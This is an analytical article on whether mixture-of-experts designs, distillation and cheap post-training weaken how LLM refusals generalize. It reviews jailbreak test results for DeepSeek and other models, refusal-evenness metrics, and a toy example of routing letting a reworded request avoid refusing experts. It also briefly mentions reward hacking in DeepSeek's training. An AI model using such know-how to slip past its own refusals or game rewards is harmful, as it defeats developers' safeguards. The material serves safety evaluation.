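# Do Cost-Saving Architectures and Training Methods Make Refusals Generalize Less Well?

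## The claim that cheap training weakens refusals

Companies that release large language models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a network. They also look for ways to make models cheaper to build and run. Since early 2025, some safety testers have suspected that some of these savings weaken refusals, so that a cheaply built model refuses a harmful request in one form and answers it in another.

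A small security test that Cisco published at the end of January 2025 did the most to spread this claim. It tested R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before its answer) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 had just drawn worldwide attention for rivalling OpenAI's o1 at what looked like a small fraction of the cost. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm Cisco had bought the year before, drew 50 prompts at random from *HarmBench* (2024), a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. They then ran an automated search for jailbreaks (rewordings or wrappings of a harmful request meant to get past a model's refusal) against R1 and several other well-known models.

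The researchers defined the attack success rate as the share of requests for which the search found a version that the model answered. Software flagged the refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. R1's attack success rate was 100%, and the test cost less than $50. Cisco wrote that the methods that had made R1 cheap to train "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and named three: distillation, reinforcement learning, and having the model check its own written reasoning, or chain of thought.

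Cisco published the comparison with other models as a chart, and most readers saw the numbers in the press. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* names the six models. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the figures for o1 and Claude, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives the figure for Llama. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* gives the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini but wrongly describes them as the share of attacks that the models blocked, when they are the share that succeeded.

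| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Prompts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

The second row is awkward for Cisco's suggestion. Llama 3.1 405B is a conventional network that Meta trained at great expense, and it held out on two prompts more than R1 did. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided between two equally weak models. There were two failed attacks in 100 attempts. The chance that both fall on Llama's side is (50 × 49) / (100 × 99), or about 0.247, and counting the equally lopsided case in which both fall on R1's side doubles it to about 0.49. A difference that chance produces half the time is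 no evidence of a difference. (If both models faced the same 50 prompts, a paired test is more apt, and it gives 0.5.)

R1 did worse than the other four. Even against GPT-4o, at 43 out of 50, the same test gives p of about 0.01. But that gap may depend on the choice of attack. *aiXamine* (2026) scores R1 at 51.79 and GPT-4o at 51.35 on three families of jailbreaks, where 100 is the best possible score.

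A bigger problem is that the experiment did not vary any of the causes Cisco proposed. R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from different companies, which trained them on different data with different methods, and any of those differences could account for the 64-point gap between them. Testing whether distillation weakens refusals requires comparing two models that differ in distillation and as little else as possible.

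Cisco's own material also counts against its list. OpenAI's o1-preview was also trained with reinforcement learning and reasons through a chain of thought, yet it had the lowest attack success rate of the six models. According to the post, DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from R1, which cannot have changed R1 itself. R1 may have learned from another company's model in a looser sense. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces DeepSeek's statement that the web pages used to train its base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose. Nobody has shown that those pages affected R1's refusals.

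Cisco's DJ Sampath put the point differently to WIRED, as quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. He said R1 might have been cheaper to build, but the investment had "perhaps not gone into" working out what safety measures it needed. His criticism is that DeepSeek may have neglected this work, which would apply equally to an expensive model whose developer had done the same.

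### Three ways to make a model cheaper

**Dense and mixture-of-experts models.** A dense model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, uses all its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) to process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many parallel subnetworks called experts, and a small router sends each token through a few of them. Some designs also add a shared expert, which processes every token, alongside these routed experts. The parameters used for a single token are called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active, or about 5.5%. Using fewer active parameters reduces the arithmetic per token roughly in proportion, both in training and in use. All the parameters must still be kept in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

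DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, puts the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of processor time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It is almost certainly the source of the "approximately $6 million" that Cisco gave for R1, although it covers V3 and not the further training that turned V3's base model into R1.

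In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). The student can learn from text the teacher generated or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They are much cheaper to run than R1, and DeepSeek gave them a good part of R1's reasoning ability without repeating the long reinforcement learning that produced it.

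Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in text, but a model that has only been pretrained does not reliably refuse anything. It learns to refuse during post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference training may follow, in which the model learns from pairs of responses ranked by people or other models. After that may come reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards the model's better responses. Safety data are the examples, rankings and rewards at any of these stages that teach a model what to refuse and how.

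Developers can save little computing in post-training. DeepSeek reports that this stage took about 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours, less than 0.2%. The savings come mostly from spending less labour on writing, ranking and checking examples. This makes it hard to tell cheap post-training apart from less safety data, which is a problem with most of the evidence on this subject.

A **refusal** is a response in which a model declines a request that its developer trained it not to fulfil. The model learns this behaviour in training, whereas a risk-control system is a separate filter that blocks or retracts unsafe exchanges. Models sometimes also decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called **over-refusal**. No safety data can cover every wording, language and setting in which a harmful request might arrive, so the developer relies on the model to generalize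 from the training examples to requests of the same kind that look different.

### Weak refusal and uneven refusal

A high attack success rate can mean that a model refuses poorly in general or that its refusals generalize poorly. Suppose one model refuses 40% of harmful requests in plain English and 40% of equally harmful requests in an unusual form, while a second refuses 95% of the plain requests and 40% of the unusual ones. The first model is weak on both, perhaps because its developers put little effort into training it to refuse. Only the second model's refusals fail to generalize, even though it is the safer of the two.

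The question is whether a mixture-of-experts design, distillation or brief post-training widens the gap between a model's refusal rate on familiar inputs and its rate on equally harmful unfamiliar ones, when safety data, size and other training are held equal. The Cisco test cannot answer this. Cisco reported results only after a search for jailbreaks, with no figure for the same 50 requests in their plain form, and the 100% attack success rate leaves no differences between requests to compare.

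*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1 on 200 HarmBench requests without any jailbreak and used an automatic classifier to judge the responses. R1 answered harmfully in 30.0% of cases, so it refused or deflected most of the requests. Under a set of jailbreaks, the harmful response rate rose to 72.5%. By this measure, R1 has learned to refuse, though rather poorly, and it refuses much less often when the wording changes.

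The same experiment included DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1 and grew out of the same base model:

| Category of request | DeepSeek-V3, harmful responses | DeepSeek-R1, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 3.6% | 46.4% |
| Cybercrime | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Harassment | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Illegal activity | 3.4% | 12.1% |
| Misinformation | 50.0% | 58.8% |
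| General harm | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| All 200 requests | 18.0% | 30.0% |

Both models are uneven across categories. The spread within a column is not very informative, because a request for a misleading article is less harmful than a request for a nerve agent, and a developer may well have wanted the model to treat them differently. The comparison across the first row is more informative. Its percentages correspond to 1 request in 28 for V3 and 13 in 28 for R1, a gap that would arise by chance about four times in ten thousand. Both models use the same router and expert design, and the gap arose in the training that followed their shared base. This is evidence against architecture as the cause, but not necessarily against cheap post-training.

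Refusals are also uneven in expensive models from large laboratories. In 2026 Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker keeps trying over several turns. The attack success rate was higher in the multi-turn conversations for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%, up from 18.10%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (24.68%, up from 2.74%), but lower for Amazon's three Nova models, which come from the cheap end of its range. The multi-turn rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that chain of thought was to blame. Cisco instead pointed out that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates tended to be wider for companies that emphasize capability in public and narrower for those that emphasize safety.

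### What government evaluators found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several low-cost models, and its first results appear to strongly support Cisco's claim. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, September 2025) reports that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's updated R1 model, R1-0528, to respond to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated.

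The gap is very large, but it is less clear that it lies between cheap models and expensive ones. Across the whole evaluation, the American models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and gpt-oss, which is itself a mixture-of-experts model with openly available weights. One American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, identifies it as GPT-5-mini. The price to users is a poor guide to the cost of training, but the American models were not uniformly the more expensive ones.

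Later official reports mostly do not settle whether cheap training weakens refusals. CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in late 2025 and published results on capability, political censorship and adoption, but none on harmful requests. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, covers only capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The evaluators had switched off the closed American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results cannot be used to compare refusals.

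The most detailed official evidence concerns another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on 30 cyber requests with a plainly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten further tasks that involved using tools over many steps to build an exploit. This looks like a clear case of uneven refusal, but the ten tasks had no overtly malicious framing, so the two sets of requests were not equally harmful on their face. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models and much more often than the American ones. CAISI ran the American models with their outside filters on and the open-weight models with none, which is how people would actually use them, so the filters may explain part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American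 models.

Some low-cost designs refuse very well in academic benchmarks from the same period. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba that activates 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters, scored 99.24 for jailbreak robustness in *aiXamine*, just above Claude-4.5 at 98.46. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), gpt-oss-120b had a harmful success rate of about 2% on plain requests and zero on jailbreaks, compared with 26.7% and 30.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

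DeepSeek's later models differ from each other almost as much. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measured an attack success rate of 0.33% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on plain harmful requests and 9.60% under jailbreaks. The rates were 11.67% and 45.33% for V3.2-Speciale, a variant with the same architecture that DeepSeek trained more heavily for reasoning.

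## Measuring how evenly a model refuses

The attack success rates of DeepSeek's later models are averages over a whole test. A model could reach 45% by answering a little under half of every kind of harmful request, or by refusing nearly everything in English and almost nothing in Swahili. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to divide the test into slices, groups of prompts that share a feature such as a language, a harm category or a style of wording, and work out a rate for each:

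*unsafe rate of a slice = harmful answers to its prompts ÷ number of its prompts*

A few simple measures then describe how far the rates differ.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Range | highest slice rate − lowest slice rate |
| Ratio | highest slice rate ÷ lowest slice rate |
| Jailbreak rise | rate for requests wrapped in a jailbreak − rate for the same requests in plain form |

The range and the ratio come from research on whether a classifier works equally well for different groups of people. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists both among the common measures. The jailbreak rise compares only two slices, and the evaluator decides in advance which one they expect to be worse, so the result can be negative.

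### When range and ratio disagree

DeepSeek has published enough figures to try out these measures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a safety report based on an in-house test. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, grouped into four broad categories, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o then labeled each answer as unsafe, safe (a relevant answer that points out the risk) or rejected (a bare refusal). The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. V3 and R1 were tested without the risk-control system that DeepSeek uses on its public service. The range and ratio are calculated from DeepSeek's figures.

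| Model | Discrimination | Illegal acts | Harm to people | Ethics | Range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 | 14.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 1.88 |
| o1 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.3 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 1.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 32.5 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 1.92 |

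R1's range is about 2.4 times as wide as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so R1 is much less even by that measure, but the two are practically tied by ratio. The results differ because R1's overall unsafe rate is also about 2.4 times as high, at 25.2% against Claude's 10.7%. Multiplying all of a model's rates by 2.4 would widen its range by the same factor without changing its ratio.

The range is more useful to someone who cares about the number of harmful answers, because 15.6 points means nearly 16 more harmful answers per hundred questions in the worst category than in the best. The ratio is closer to the question of whether refusals generalize, since it partly separates unevenness from general weakness, but it becomes unstable when the lowest rate is small. o1 has the lowest overall unsafe rate in the table, at 9.0%, but also the highest ratio, because it gave very few unsafe answers in one category.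 The ratio also depends on whether one counts the unsafe answers or the rest. Dividing the best category's share of answers that were *not* unsafe by the worst category's gives 1.23 for R1 and 1.08 for Claude, which makes R1 look less even again. An odds ratio, which divides the odds of an unsafe answer in the worst category by the odds in the best, is the same whichever answers one counts. It is 2.37 for R1 and 2.02 for Claude. No single number fully describes how evenly a model refuses, so evaluators should publish the rate for each slice.

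Chance inflates all of these measures. Even if a model's true rate is the same everywhere, luck will push some slices up and others down, and the range picks out the extremes. Lum and colleagues show that the effect is worst when slices are small, and for the variance across slices they give its exact size:

*expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the slices*

DeepSeek's percentages are consistent with categories of 320, 440, 200 and 160 questions. With categories this size, a model that was equally unsafe in every category would still show an average gap of about 6 points between its highest and lowest rates if it had R1's overall unsafe rate, and about 4 points if it had Claude's. If DeepSeek had instead compared the 28 kinds of harm, with 40 questions each, such a model would have shown a gap of about 28 points at R1's rate. Subtracting the variance expected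 from chance lowers the standard deviation across the four categories from 7.4 to 6.9 points for R1 and from 2.9 to 2.3 for Claude. The true chance variation is probably larger, because the Chinese and English versions of a question are not independent. R1's spread is too wide to be due to chance, but a good part of Claude's could be.

As with the HarmBench categories, these questions are not equally harmful, so some of the spread may be deliberate. Categories may also reveal less about generalization than expected. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used factor analysis on refusals in a multilingual test and found one dominant factor, meaning that models which refused one kind of harm tended to refuse the others too. Comparing refusals across languages and wordings is more informative, because the evaluator can ask the same question in each.

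### Why over-refusal belongs beside the unsafe rate

The range of a model's refusal rates is zero if it refuses everything or answers everything. In an audit in *Position* (2026), the model almost never refused anyone, so its refusal rates for four demographic groups differed by only 0.125 percentage points, or one response in 800. Its use of stereotyped keywords, however, differed by about 5 points across the same groups.

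Evaluators can catch these cases by also measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal in 21 open-weight models, along with the share of toxic prompts that each model answered unsafely. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.032), so models that refused more harmless prompts were not reliably safer on toxic ones. On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still answered 11.70% of toxic ones unsafely, while the rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%.

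Over-refusal also needs to be measured separately for each slice, such as each language. A developer could close a gap between two languages by making the model refuse more in the weaker one regardless of content, and this would look like progress in a table of unsafe rates. Something like this may already happen by accident. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Safety training can also make responses to harmless prompts worse without causing refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared safety-trained models with counterparts that lacked the training, and on two of three sets of harmless prompts, a substantial part of the loss in quality did not come from refusals.

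All of the questions in DeepSeek's test were risky, so its "rejected" column does not measure over-refusal. The refusal rate also does not determine the unsafe rate. o1 rejected 50.4% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 3.6%, yet their unsafe rates were within two percentage points of each other. Claude mostly addressed the topic and warned about the risk, which DeepSeek counts as the best outcome.

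### The same questions in other languages and wordings

DeepSeek also translated its test into 50 languages, using a language model with human correction, and translated only a sample of the questions for the less common ones. This produced 9,330 questions. The results are hard to compare with the unsafe rates because DeepSeek switched to a score, with 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and 0 for an unsafe answer, as a percentage of the maximum. In terms of the earlier rates, the score works out as

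*score = 100 − unsafe rate − 0.2 × rejection rate*

Applying this formula to the Chinese and English results gives baselines that DeepSeek did not publish, one for each model. The table shows these alongside the results for 50 languages and under jailbreaks, again without DeepSeek's filter.

| Model | Score, Chinese and English | Score, 50 languages | Languages below 60 | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Jailbreak rise |
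|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 0 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 1 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 75.2 | 2 | 22.0% | 30.4% | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6 | 88.3 | 0 | 10.7% | 26.2% | 15.5 |

R1 looks even across languages. Its score is about the same as GPT-4o's and does not fall when the test moves beyond Chinese and English, whereas V3's falls by about 5.5 points. R1 also scores no lower than 60, DeepSeek's threshold for high risk, in any language. The threshold is crude because it treats a score of 61 the same as a score of 90, but it would reveal a collapse in a rare language.

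DeepSeek also tested the models against jailbreaks, collecting 2,232 templates and attaching them at random to the original questions. R1's unsafe rate more than tripled, and its rise was over three times V3's. The unsafe rates of o1 and Qwen2.5 72B, which are not in the table, rose by 3.1 and 15.9 points. Of these models, R1 therefore refuses most evenly across languages but by far the least evenly across wordings, so a measure of evenness needs to specify which kind of variation it covers.

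The share of rejected questions moved in a telling way too. It rose from 5.4% to 25.2% for Qwen2.5 and from 17.1% to 57.3% for GPT-4o, perhaps because the wording of a jailbreak is itself a warning sign. For R1 it fell from 5.6% to 1.9%. (DeepSeek's summary has rejections rising in all the tested models, which is wrong for R1 without the filter.)

A jailbreak rise is meaningful only if both rates allow the same number of attempts. If a model answers a given request harmfully with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a 1% probability becomes 98% over 392 tries, and that published comparisons have compared a rate from many tries with a rate from single tries. DeepSeek's design appears to avoid this problem by pairing questions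 with templates at random. Its 85.9% therefore measures a different quantity from the 100% in the Cisco test, which came from searching for any version that worked.

### DeepSeek-V3 against R1

V3 and R1 share a base model and a mixture-of-experts design, so the architecture cannot explain the gap between them under jailbreaks or on the plain HarmBench requests. The architecture could still be weakening refusals in both models, but only a comparison with dense models would show this.

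R1's post-training used more compute than V3's. DeepSeek reports that the final training of R1 took 41,000 GPU hours, about eight times the roughly 5,000 used for all of V3's post-training. Preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 hours, and R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, took 101,000. If a lack of post-training compute made refusals fragile, V3 should have done worse than R1.

R1's training also covered safety. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on V3's fine-tuning examples. It also built a safety reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, by training it on answers to 106,000 prompts, labeled safe or unsafe. This model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answers. Most of the reinforcement learning, though, rewarded correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the rewards for general helpfulness and harmlessness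 applied only in the final 400. DeepSeek found that using these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without getting better. R1 thus differs from V3 in the amount and content of its post-training and in writing a long reasoning trace before its answer, so comparing the two cannot show which of these differences matters.

On the plain questions, R1 gave about 85 more unsafe answers than V3, and about 81 of those concerned illegal acts or harm to people. The two models were equally safe on questions about discrimination. Requests about illegal acts often call for a working procedure, and training on hard technical problems may make a model more likely to supply one, but DeepSeek did not test this.

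Part of the difference may come from judging R1's reasoning trace as well as its final answer. DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, where a higher score is safer. Without the filter, V3 scored 67.0. R1 scored 58.0 when the judge saw only the final answer and 35.0 when it also saw the reasoning trace. So the trace accounts for 23 of the 32 points between V3 and R1. Counting the trace is legitimate, since a user can read harmful details there as easily as in the answer. But failing to keep details out of the trace is a different fault from failing to refuse, and DeepSeek's jailbreak results do not separate the two.

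In at least one test, R1 refused more often than V3. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, found that R1 refused 67.60% of risky questions in Chinese and V3 refused 59.83%. R1 did worse on a separate multiple-choice task of recognizing risky content, with 71.41% correct against V3's 84.17%. Refusal rates differed greatly between the two categories of question. R1 refused 93.98% of questions about violations of values but only 31.98% of those about discrimination, and V3 had nearly the same gap. Yet none of R1's answers were harmful, and only 0.43% of V3's were. When the models didn't refuse, they mostly answered harmlessly, so these refusal rates are weak evidence about unsafe behaviour. They are no evidence about jailbreaks, which Zhang and colleagues did not try.

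### Filters, judges and test composition

**Filters.** A filter can make a model look more resistant to jailbreaks than it is on its own. DeepSeek's risk-control system checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3, which reviews them against a set of safety rules. The service can then retract the answer. With this filter on, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks drops from 85.9% to 4.3%, below its filtered rate of 8.5% on the plain questions. The jailbreak rise becomes −4.2 points, and 87.3% of the questions end in a rejection.

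For other companies' models, DeepSeek reports the combined effect of the model and any outside filters its developer runs. The unfiltered R1 figures therefore compare a bare model with complete services such as Claude's. The filtered figures compare R1 with those services on equal terms, but reveal little about R1's own refusals. DeepSeek's commentary does not always distinguish the two. It describes R1 as doing exceptionally well on illegal and criminal behaviour, which fits the filtered rate of 6.6% but not the unfiltered rate of 28.9%, the worst of the six.

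A filter can also change how evenly a model appears to refuse. DeepSeek's filter cut V3's unsafe rate from 17.3% to 3.2% on illegal acts, but only from 20.3% to 8.1% on discrimination. With the filter, V3 was more even by range, which narrowed from 7.2 points to 5.0, but less even by ratio, which rose from 1.55 to 2.61.

**Judges.** Most of these tests rely on a language model to decide which answers are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the consequence as a formula. If a model's true unsafe rate is *α*, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

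*reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)*

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Error rates of 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second, produce exactly these results.

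The same thing can happen between slices of one model. If the judge has the same error rates on every slice, the reported range shrinks to (TPR − FPR) times the true range, or 60% of it in this example. If its error rates differ between slices, for example because it is less accurate in Bengali than in English or on long reasoning traces, it can make refusals look uneven when they are even.

DeepSeek found that GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample, but does not break this figure down by model, language or type of attack. An error of up to 5% is small compared with a rise of 60.7 points but large compared with Claude's range of 6.6 points. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models score all of their results, and the scores correlated almost perfectly on over-refusal (0.990) but poorly on harmful answers (0.356). The two judges put the unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-8B at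 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference that would make any ratio built on such figures unreliable.

Judges also differ in what they measure. *HarmBench* counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly attempts the task, even if the result would not work. CAISI measured both compliance and detail when it tested GLM-5.2, and found that the most effective jailbreak often made the model's answers less detailed. A rise in compliance under a jailbreak does not always mean a matching rise in useful harmful information.

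**Test composition.** A model can seem to refuse too rarely on one part of a test because the prompts there are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Without any jailbreak, models had complied with up to 94% of the prompts in some categories. One category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine to answer.

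Slices may also contain different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. Models refuse more of the harmful ones, so a slice with many of them will have a high refusal rate whatever its topic. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by computing each slice's refusal rates for harmless and toxic prompts separately, then averaging the two, weighted by each type's share of the whole test. In their data, the correction moved refusal rates for demographic groups by up to 1.16 points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points in Teuken, a European model.

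DeepSeek offers an explanation of this kind for R1's HarmBench score of 35, saying that R1 did badly on intellectual property, for example by failing to refuse a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". This can explain only part of the low score. Copyright prompts make up 100 of the 400 text prompts in *HarmBench*, so if DeepSeek used the standard mixture, they account for at most 25 of the 65 points that R1 lost. Even if R1 failed all of them, it must also have failed 160 of the other 300, or 53%. The scoring may also have made the copyright prompts lower R1's score more than they should. HarmBench's own method marks a copyright answer as harmful only if it contains the protected text, whereas DeepSeek used GPT-4o as the judge and seems to have counted failing to refuse as harmful.

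*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 gave harmful responses to 30.0% of 200 HarmBench requests, none of them about copyright, which makes the score of 35 look even stranger. If those were the benchmark's 200 standard prompts, R1 failed 60 of them, and a score of 35, which means 260 failures out of 400, would require it to fail all of the other 200. The score of 58 for final answers alone requires only 108 failures among those other 200, which is much easier to believe. The two tests most likely disagree because DeepSeek's judge read the reasoning trace, a factor that DeepSeek's explanation doesn't mention.

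## How expert routing could make refusals uneven

The architecture that DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share may weaken refusals in both. A mixture-of-experts model processes different inputs with different parameters, so a refusal learned on one kind of input could depend on parameters the model never uses for another kind.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network transforms the result. The experts replace only the feed-forward network, so every token still uses the same attention parameters.

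*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the calculation for a single token. Let *u* be the token's vector after attention. Each routed expert *i* has a learned vector *eᵢ*, and the router scores the expert by how well the two vectors match:

*sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)*

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The router selects the *K* experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights, called gates, that add up to 1:

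*gᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (sum of the selected experts' scores) if expert i is selected, and 0 otherwise*

The layer then adds everything together:

*output = u + Σ Sⱼ(u) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(u)*

Here *Sⱼ* are the shared experts, which have no gate, and *Eᵢ* are the routed experts. The first term carries forward what earlier layers computed, so a harmfulness signal from an early layer can reach later layers regardless of which experts the router selects.

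Without balancing, a router may send nearly every token to a few experts, and the others learn very little. DeepSeek prevents this by adding a small bias to each expert's score when selecting the top *K*, but not when calculating the gate values. After each training step, it lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones.

The shared experts come from an earlier DeepSeek design. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) argued that without them, routed experts waste capacity by each learning the same common knowledge. Shared experts process every token, so they can hold that knowledge and leave the routed experts free to specialize. Refusing harmful requests seems like common knowledge in this sense, but the design doesn't force a model to store it in the shared experts.

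### One request in two wordings

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, first as a plain question and then as part of a short story. In a toy layer with invented numbers, there is one shared expert and four routed experts, of which the router selects two. Each expert used adds a fixed amount to a refusal score. The shared expert adds 0.5, and the model refuses if the total is above 1.

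| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards refusal | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Router score, plain question | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gate, plain question | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Router score, story | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gate, story | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For the plain question, the total is 0.5 + (0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 2) = 3.1, and the model refuses. For the story, the router selects C and D, which add nothing, so the total is 0.5 and the model answers.

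This outcome could easily change. If the story had activated A and C, with gates of 0.4 and 0.6, the total would have been 1.7 and the model would have refused. It would also have refused both versions if the shared expert had added 1.5. Routing produces uneven refusals only if the two wordings share few experts that promote refusal and nothing else in the network compensates.

A real model repeats this selection for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter chat model has 27 such layers, each with two shared experts and 64 routed experts, six of which are active for each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so two wordings of a request will rarely follow exactly the same path. But with so many layers, there are also many chances for at least one refusing expert to be active.

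### Three routes to uneven refusal

**Safety examples may train only the experts they reach.** Training adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the model's error. An expert with a gate of zero has no effect on the output for that token, so training on the token leaves the expert unchanged. If the safety data contain plain questions but no stories, experts A and B learn to refuse while C and D do not. A dense model has a milder version of this problem. Different inputs activate different neurons in its feed-forward networks, but no router shuts off whole blocks of them.

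**Each routed expert may get less training signal.** In the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, an average routed expert processes 6/64, or 9.4%, of the tokens in the safety data, while a shared expert processes all of them. The gates reduce the signal further by scaling each expert's effect on the output, but the optimizers developers normally use cancel much of this second reduction.

The 9.4% is an average, so a particular expert's share could be very different. Load balancing evens out the work over large batches of mixed text, but safety examples may be distributed differently. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that balancing over a larger batch lets some experts take more tokens from a particular domain. If ten of the 64 experts each processed 40% of the safety tokens, the other 54 would process an average of 3.7% each.

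An expert that trains on only 9.4% of the tokens also handles about 9.4% of them in use, so it has less to learn and the smaller training signal matters less. If every expert were undertrained to the same degree, the model would refuse poorly in general. Refusals would become uneven only if some experts were more undertrained than others.

**Safety training may change the routing without fixing the experts.** Safety training also updates the router. Sending stories about burglary to A and B may reduce the error faster than teaching C and D to refuse. The model would then pass any test that resembles its training, but C and D would still give harmful answers, and the router may send them a prompt with new wording.

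### Where refusal sits

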